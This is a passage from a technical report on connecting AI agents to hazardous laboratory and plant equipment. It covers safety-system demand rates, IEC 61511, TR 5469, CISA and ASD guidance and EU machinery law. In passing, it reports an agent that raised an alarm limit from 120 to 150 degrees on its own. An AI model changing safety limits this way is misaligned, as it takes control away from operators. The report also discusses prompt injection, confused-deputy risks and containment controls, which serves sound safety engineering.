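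Separation should extend to the sensors. IEC 61511 does not allow a safety function to share a device with ordinary control if the device's failure would both create the danger and require the SIS to act, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The thermometer stuck at 85 degrees in the earlier heater example is this kind of device.

### When the agent keeps calling on the SIS

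Even an agent that cannot touch the SIS can affect the accident rate by making the process need it more often.

Suppose the owner tests the safety instrumented system (SIS) once a year, and hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of *λ* a year. A failure that happens at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average, so the SIS is out of action *λ*/2 of the time. An average failure probability of 0.01 therefore means *λ* is 0.02, or one hidden failure every 50 years. If the SIS has to act once every ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

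Suppose an agent takes over and pushes the reactor to its limit every week. If the safety instrumented system (SIS) has a 0.01 chance of failing each time, multiplying gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 accidents a year, or about one every two years. That estimate can't be right, because the SIS breaks only once in 50 years and prevents accidents the rest of the time.

The multiplication counts each failure many times. A broken SIS stays broken for 26 weeks on average before its yearly test, and weekly demands over that time give the 0.52 (0.02 × 26). But the first demand causes an accident, and someone then repairs the SIS. Each failure leads to one accident at most, so the accident rate approaches 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years, which is still twenty times the original rate.

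Every demand the SIS handles also tests it. With weekly demands, a failure stays hidden for no more than a week, so the chance that the SIS is broken at any given demand is about 0.02/52, or 0.0004, instead of 0.01. Multiplying that by 52 demands gives 0.02 again.

If demands arrive at random at an average of *D* a year and the test remains yearly, the accident rate is

*λ* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*D*)) / *D*].

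| Demands | Simple multiplication, per year | Corrected rate, per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 1,030 years |
| One a year | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 136 years |
| One a month | 0.12 | 0.018 | 55 years |
| One a week | 0.52 | 0.0196 | 51 years |

The two methods agree while demands are rare and start to diverge at around one a year, which is also where the standards divide low demand from higher demand. HSE classes a system with up to one demand a year as low demand and judges it by its probability of failing on a demand. It judges systems with more frequent demands by their rate of dangerous failures. IEC 61511 notes that with more than one demand a year, the rate of hazardous events is no higher than the SIS's dangerous failure rate. In the example, 0.02 failures a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

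More frequent testing, the usual way to improve an SIS, also loses most of its value when demands are frequent. Monthly tests would cut the accident rate about twelvefold if there is one demand in ten years, but by only about a fifth if there is one a week, because the next demand usually arrives before the next test. The owner then needs a more reliable SIS or fewer demands. Bounds on the agent's setpoints can prevent many of the demands, though they receive little credit as protection.

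The ceiling of 0.02 also assumes that weekly use doesn't wear out the shutdown valve and that the SIS fails only by breaking. If the agent creates a danger that the SIS cannot detect, such as a hot spot far from its sensor, every such event can cause an accident even though the SIS isn't broken.

### Checking the assumed demand rate

IEC 61511 requires the owner to compare the actual demand rate with the rate the team assumed, and to investigate the cause of each demand. With an agent, this could give an early warning. If the assumed rate is one demand in ten years, the chance of two in a given month is roughly 1 in 29,000, so an owner who sees two can safely conclude that the assumption was wrong.

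A quiet period is much weaker evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, a year without a demand shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three a year. Showing that it is below one in ten years would take 30 years without a demand. No pilot project lasts that long, so an owner who connects an agent to hazardous equipment should design for frequent demands from the start.

The owner can also directly limit the rate of demands on the SIS by requiring a manual reset, like the one on the heater's cut-out. If a person has to find out why the SIS acted before resetting it, the agent cannot cause a demand every week unless someone allows a restart every week.

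### Is a new model a change?

IEC 61511 requires owners to document, review and approve every change to the safety instrumented system (SIS) other than a like-for-like replacement. If an engineer swaps a relay for another of the same type, the new relay fails in the same ways and the earlier analysis still holds.

A new model version needs a review, even though the rule, read literally, does not cover it. The model is in the control system, not the safety instrumented system, but the hazard analysis assumes a demand rate that the agent's behaviour affects. A new version may accept the same tools and return the same kinds of calls, yet take larger steps towards a target or keep trying for longer, so it cannot be treated as a like-for-like replacement.

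The same can be true of a prompt. The one real success in the diode trial depended on numbers in the prompt. If someone had deleted them while tidying it, Claude would probably have gone back to crossing the threshold.

Reviewing every request to an agent would make the agent useless. A workable rule is to review any change to the setup, which includes the model version, standing instructions, tool definitions, bounds and alarm limits, but not ordinary requests within the approved bounds. Similarly, a plant operator may choose any setpoint in the permitted range without review. Cloud providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the owner should fix the exact version where the provider allows it and rerun a standard set of tests when the model changes.

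How much review a new model needs depends on how much the safety analysis relies on the agent. If the analysis doesn't count on the agent to reduce risk, and the SIS can handle frequent demands, the owner only has to check that the new model can't create new kinds of danger, not that it is as careful as the old one. If the analysis counts on the agent to notice a fault and stop, the owner has to show that every new version does so, and the trials so far suggest that this would take a lot of work.

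### Working while the protection is off

A technician sometimes has to switch off, or bypass, part of an SIS to test or repair it. IEC 61511 requires the designers to specify how people will clear each bypass, and the owner to decide what extra precautions apply until then. If an SIS with no backup has a fault, those precautions must reduce the risk at least as much as the working system did.

An agent makes bypassing a safety instrumented system (SIS) more dangerous because it creates more demands, which are situations where the SIS must act. During an eight-hour bypass, the chance of a demand is about 1 in 11,000 if demands come once in ten years, but about 1 in 21 if they come once a week. Agents also work at night, when people are least likely to notice a bypass that someone forgot to clear in the afternoon.

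The simplest precaution is to have the bypass switch also block the agent's commands. The standard already calls for an alarm while a bypass is active, so the signal often exists. The owner should connect that signal to the gateway so that the gateway blocks the commands, rather than send the agent a message it may misread.

### AI inside the safety function, or outside it

IEC 61508 barely covers AI. Its part on software, from 2010, lists the use of AI to correct faults among the possible techniques for a safety system. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. This guidance covers AI within the safety system, not an AI that operates the plant while a conventional safety instrumented system protects it.

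ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469), a technical report published in January 2024, distinguishes three situations: AI that performs part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps people design safety functions. An agent that runs a reactor with a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) is in the second situation. If a model decided when the SIS should act, it would be in the first.

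The full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, offers a scheme with two scales. One describes how the AI is used:

- At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system while it runs.
- At Level B, engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system.
- At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At Level D, the AI is outside and has no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour.

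The other scale describes how well engineers can assess the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are adequate for Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will likely fall into Class II or III. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, since nobody can specify in advance what it should do with every possible input.

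For Class III technology at Levels A to C, the report says no suitable set of methods was known at the time of publication. At Level D, existing standards apply to every class. There is therefore no accepted way to put a language model in charge of a safety function, but there is an accepted way to use a model that a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS) fully contains.

Most agents that run hazardous equipment would fall between those two cases. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the agent with weekly demands does. Read strictly, the scheme offers no method for such an agent, but the scheme is only an example in a technical report, not a set of requirements.

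An owner could also try to bring the agent to Level D by designing the SIS for the highest demand rate the agent can cause and capping that rate with manual resets. Nothing the agent did within those limits would then invalidate the assumed demand rate. This argument seems reasonable, but an assessor might still object that the agent can create dangers the SIS does not detect.

Levels A to C also allow the AI to learn only during development, not while it is in use, which may affect agents. Claude's weights did not change at Genentech, but the team saved a lesson about bubbles for later runs, and the agent behaved differently afterwards. The report predates this way of working, so it is unclear whether saving a lesson would count as learning.

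TR 5469 also discusses using conventional software to supervise an AI controller, and warns that simple limits can be too tight or in the wrong place. If they are too tight, the AI does little more than follow the limiter, and the owner loses the benefit of the AI. Limits on commands alone also fail for equipment that responds slowly. A heater can run safely at full power when the sample is at 20 degrees but not when it is at 98, so the limit has to depend on the measured temperature as well as the command.

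A human supervisor does not always help. The report describes a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it is going strangely slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. A technician who speeds up an agent's very slow pipetting could make the same kind of mistake if the agent chose that speed to avoid foam.

### The standard in preparation

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. The new document's three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists.

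The comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the requirements from the German standards body DIN, lists them as a project for use alongside the existing safety standards. The scope keeps the three situations from TR 5469, so conventional protection around an AI-controlled machine remains a separate case. Owners who connect agents now have to work from the older standards and the 2024 report.

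### Errors without a failure rate

Those standards fit the SIS well but the agent badly, mainly because of how they treat failure. IEC 61511 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and similar processes, from systematic failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but thousands of similar relays fail at a steady rate, and the calculations in this section depend on such rates. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in a specification, and recurs whenever that cause does, even after the equipment is repaired or restarted. According to the standard, statistics cannot quantify systematic failures because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

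A model's errors are mostly systematic, although they can look random. If an agent misreads a procedure in three runs out of ten, that rate applies only to the model, prompt and bench tested, and changing any of them can change it completely. A relay's failure rate depends much less on what the relay switches.

A success rate alone does not establish a safety integrity level (SIL). QuEra's recovery program missed 5 of 700 trials, or 0.7%, which falls in the band for SIL 2. QuEra does not claim that level, and the trials would not support it. The uncertainty in the result extends into the band for SIL 1. More importantly, the five misses shared a cause, so the rate depends on how often that cause occurs, and a second copy of the program would probably miss the same cases.

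The standards control systematic failures by setting rules for how people develop software. Engineers write down what the program must do, review each part, and test the program against each requirement. This can work for a script that an agent has written, but not for the model itself. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance as one of the basic problems in testing AI. It accepts statistical testing as part of the evidence, provided the test conditions are similar enough to those in real use. The owner of a plant that makes one product can arrange such conditions, but this is much harder when an agent gets a different request every day.

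### New sequences and new experiments

In a plant hazard analysis, the team usually works through a known operating procedure and asks what happens if each step comes late, twice or not at all. An agent may combine steps in ways nobody has written down. Ten commands allow 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten, so no team can go through them all. TR 5469 says that operating in complex, incompletely defined environments creates uncertainty "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments".

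The team can avoid much of this by analysing physical conditions instead of procedures. A reactor becomes dangerous above a certain temperature whatever sequence of commands heated it, so an SIS that measures the temperature protects against all of them. This approach is perhaps the most useful thing the standards offer to someone connecting an agent.

IEC 61511 requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several relief valves opening into the same pipe at once. A pipetting robot can create many such combinations by mixing liquids, and the deck usually has no sensor that can detect when two liquids are unsafe to mix.

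Laboratories also change their work faster than the standards are designed for. In a plant, the hazard analysis, design, installation and testing come before years of steady operation, and the owner reviews each later change. A laboratory may change its reagents or protocols from one day to the next, and it has no records from which to estimate how often something will go wrong. IEC 61511 permits methods that don't need numerical targets, so a laboratory can still rank its hazards, but it should not put much trust in a figure such as one accident in 1,000 years.

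Many laboratory losses also fall outside the scope of these standards. IEC 61511 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, and mentions financial losses only as something the team may find useful to consider. An agent that ruins the last sample of a rare protein has caused no harm in this sense. If that is the worst that can happen at a bench, a full safety analysis would be excessive, and the spare portions, rehearsals and approvals described in earlier sections are more useful.

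Where people could be hurt, the laboratory can do a hazard analysis for a set of operating limits instead of for each experiment. The limits might allow up to 50 mL of liquid, no temperature above 100 degrees, and only 12 named liquids on the deck. A protocol within these limits needs no new analysis, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, but adding a thirteenth liquid requires a review. Twelve liquids form 66 pairs, which a chemist could check in an afternoon. Some mixtures are dangerous only with a third ingredient, and there are 220 combinations of three. Removing four liquids that the day's work doesn't need would reduce the combinations of three to 56.

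## What rules and guidance apply to connecting a model to equipment?

Most official guidance on connecting AI to equipment is voluntary and aimed mainly at operators of power stations, water works and similar infrastructure. A laboratory that limits its robot to 12 named liquids also does so by choice. The European Union has binding rules, but they mostly apply to people who build or alter machines, and several are not yet in effect.

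### The December 2025 guidance

The most relevant guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes.

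To show where AI fits in, the agencies use the Purdue Model, a widely accepted way of dividing a plant's systems into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Operator panels and supervision of one line or process | Early signs of equipment faults |
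| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Agents and language models that improve business processes, analysis of plant data |

Language models typically belong to Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is common practice, not a ban, but it makes the agents in the earlier trials unusual. When Hofmann and colleagues' agent writes 80 to a PLC, the model is in a data centre outside the plant, but its command takes effect at Level 1.

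The firmest advice comes from CISA and its partners, who write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because the models can invent plausible but false answers. They mean functional safety, so the advice covers decisions such as when to shut down a reactor. It doesn't rule out a model that chooses setpoints while a separate safety instrumented system protects the process. But an agent can easily make a safety decision by accident, as the one in the previous section did when it raised an alarm limit from 120 to 150 degrees.

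The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes the control logic, they suggest using a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the state of the process as a trigger for involving a person. For example, an owner could let an agent set a heater between 20 and 60 degrees on its own but require approval above 60. This would need far fewer approvals than requiring one for every write.

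Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control, and the owner should decide beforehand what triggers the switch. Switching back is easy for a heater with its own thermostat but harder for work that people used to do by hand, because they lose the skill if they never practise it. QuEra's specialist can still relock the laser, but someone hired after the agent took over might not know how.

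A smaller recommendation, which would help with almost any agent, is that logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses a technician's login, nobody can later tell which of them changed the setpoint.

### Control without a standing way in

The advice on network access is the hardest to reconcile with an agent, because CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. Remote access should use the plant's existing entry points, such as a demilitarised zone (a buffer network between the office and the plant) or a jump host (a controlled computer that users must log in to first). A US advisory of August 2026 on attacks against industrial controllers is another reason to keep these controllers off the open internet.

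A model that predicts when a generator will fail only needs to receive data from the equipment, but an agent that turns down a heater must be able to send it commands.

The simplest way to satisfy both is advisory control, as in QIAGEN's trial, because only readings leave the plant and a person inside makes any change. But that person has to be on site, which rules out most of the overnight work that makes agents attractive.

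Scripted control also works for repetitive jobs. The agent writes a program on a test rig, as it did at QuEra, and the plant runs the program after people have reviewed it. The agencies likewise recommend testing on dedicated equipment first. This arrangement probably fits the guidance best, because the plant ends up running conventional automation.

An owner can also run a small model inside the plant's network, much as Diao and colleagues did at their microscope, so that no command comes from outside. The owner then cannot use the strongest models. The advice about human involvement still applies, because a local model can make the same mistakes as a remote one.

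If a model in the cloud has to act during a job, it can leave its requests in the buffer network. A gateway inside the plant collects them every few seconds, checks them and carries them out. Every connection then starts from inside, so the plant has no port open to the outside. But commands still travel inwards, and anyone who takes over the agent can send any request that the gateway accepts, so security depends on how well it checks them. Collecting requests every five seconds could also lengthen the agent's turn from 6.5 to 11.5 seconds, in which time the heater from the earlier example would warm the sample by 23 degrees.

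The last option is to open access through the jump host for one job and close it afterwards. An agent that works eight hours a week then has access for less than 5% of the week. If it works every night, the owner is more or less back to standing access.

The guidance doesn't work through any of these cases. Both of its worked examples are about predictive maintenance, and in one of them the AI can only read data. The guidance is also voluntary, so an owner who gives an agent permanent access to a PLC doesn't break any rule in it.

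### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, deals directly with agents. It covers office IT and refers readers to the December document for governance in operational technology (OT), but much of it also applies to physical equipment.

The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks but sets no threshold for physical work. On a strict reading, an agent could dilute a coloured dye but not run a chemical reactor. QuEra's laser is harder to classify because a mistake probably wouldn't injure anyone but could damage expensive equipment.

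Designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval, so Claude's habit of stopping to ask at QuEra would not be enough. They should classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, much as the earlier table did for ten commands of a pipetting robot.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" that collects information and an "Actuator" that acts. In a laboratory, the agent that reads papers and instrument manuals would have no permission to move anything. This helps if a document contains hidden instructions, but much less if the Actuator carries out every request from the Reader, a weakness known as the "confused deputy" problem. The Actuator therefore needs its own limits on what it can do.

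Another warning is about software that checks permissions only at start-up and keeps using them after they should have lapsed. The trapped-ion filter's stored approvals have a similar weakness.

Some of the advice needs adapting for physical equipment. The agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and call a person. For a physical device, "stop" should mean "go to the safe state", which for a cooling pump means running. The rollback advice covers restoring an earlier version of the agent, which won't restore an overheated sample.

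The most useful recommendation for hazardous equipment may be to use System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying dangers in how people, software and machines interact, even when no part has failed. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed it. Unlike the calculations in the previous section, it doesn't depend on failure rates.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

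*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the 2026 amendments gives the same date. Machines placed on the market before then fall under the older 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The regulation requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, to a machine does not lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that incoming commands will be safe. This adds a legal argument to the engineering ones for putting limits close to the hardware.

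Control systems must withstand faults, errors in their own logic, foreseeable human mistakes and foreseeable malicious attacks without creating a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the operator nor the machine may change settings in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. A robot arm that let an agent raise a protective speed limit would break this rule. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration and be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years.

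Other requirements address the link faults described earlier. The machine must not create a hazard when the network connection is lost or when it returns, at which point a burst of old commands may arrive. Before a start, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must block the start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. An agent in a data centre cannot look behind the machine, so a sensor that blocks the start is usually the better choice.

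Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps the record for a year. An independent body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

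The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a language model counts. An agent that reuses saved lessons, as Claude did at Genentech, raises the same question here as under TR 5469. In the preamble, the European Union says that a manufacturer's risk assessment should cover any intended evolution in behaviour and any software updates the manufacturer already foresees. A company that sells a machine with a built-in agent should therefore also consider the next model version.

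### When the owner becomes the manufacturer

Most owners will connect an agent to a machine they already have. Under the regulation, this can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

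Suppose a robot arm has always repeated one fixed movement, and an agent now moves it in new ways. If protecting people nearby requires a light curtain wired into the arm's safety controller, connecting the agent is probably a substantial modification, and whoever connected it would then have to assess the arm against the regulation again. If a bolted stop is enough and the safety controller stays as it was, connecting the agent probably isn't a substantial modification. The test is what protection the change requires, so an owner cannot avoid reassessment by leaving out a light curtain that is needed.

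A manufacturer that plans for agents, as Tecan is doing by adding MHS support to its liquid handlers, keeps more of the responsibility because it has foreseen the connection.

A laboratory can also create a new machine by linking existing ones. The definition of machinery includes several machines arranged and controlled as a whole, which could well describe an arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader under one agent. The European Union treats people who build machinery for their own use as manufacturers, so a research group that writes software to link its instruments may take on all of a manufacturer's obligations without realizing it.

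### Safety components under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product must undergo an independent assessment, which most machinery does not need.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how this works for machines. The European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly. The new requirements have to offer a consistent level of protection, so the change should affect which law manufacturers consult more than how safe their machines have to be. The amendments also moved several dates:

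| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses the AI Act lists separately, such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products, and the AI requirements for machinery must apply by the same date |

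A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like automation, convenience and performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent that controls a press can fall on either side of this line. Its purpose is automation, which points to the exclusion. But if its mistake could crush someone's hand, it is a safety component, whatever the seller calls it. If independent guards would stop the press first, the owner can reasonably argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody. The legal question and the engineering question then both depend on how independent the protection is.

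### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has made several commitments about the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it developed, though no law requires them. It says it will use the research preview to build further safety evaluations with its partners, and that it is developing a "physical safety roadmap". It also promises guidance on deploying MHS safely when it makes the standard open source. For now, it says expert oversight is still needed because of the limits of Claude's spatial and physical reasoning.

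On 20 November 2026, nearly three months after the launch, the company's announcement still described all three as in progress or planned, and gave no dates. The deployment guidance isn't late, because it depends on the open-source release. But laboratories in the preview are connecting equipment now and would benefit from having the guidance before the release.

According to Anthropic, the roadmap is meant to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. Misuse is a real risk, but the trials so far mostly involved well-meaning users whose agents made mistakes, and the safety evaluations would have to cover such mistakes. Anthropic's usage policies also don't bind anyone who connects a competitor's model through MHS, though the limits in the driver would still apply if the owner has set them well.

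### Who falls outside the rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. This exclusion may cover a rig that a physics group builds for one experiment, but it does not cover a commercial pipetting robot that stays on the bench for ten years, even if the robot is used only for research.

Machinery must have a drive system and at least one moving part, so the regulation doesn't cover many instruments, such as plain hot plates and laser diodes. Other product laws cover their electrical safety, but those laws were not written with agents in mind.

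The December 2025 guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure, and few laboratories fall into that group. University and company laboratories still have to follow ordinary workplace safety law, and the employer normally remains responsible for its staff's safety whatever software runs the equipment. That law is meant to protect people in the laboratory, so it offers little help if an agent destroys a patient's last sample or a year's work.

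The laboratory has to decide for itself who is answerable for those losses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend clearly assigning responsibility for an agent's errors. This matters most where several people each did part of the work. The driver's author and the laboratory, for example, may each have assumed that the other would set the limits. A sensible minimum is to name one person for each device who approves its limits, decides which actions need confirmation and can disconnect the agent. That person should know the equipment, so whoever is best at connecting software may not be suitable.

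Hobbyists have even less guidance to rely on. Someone in the EU who builds a motorised arm for personal use legally counts as its manufacturer, but an inspector is unlikely to visit. The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover a person who connects an agent to a $7 laser diode, and the AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve the agents' actions. At home, that person is usually the hobbyist, who also chooses the power supply, so it is worth fitting a resistor that keeps the current below a dangerous level before giving the agent control.
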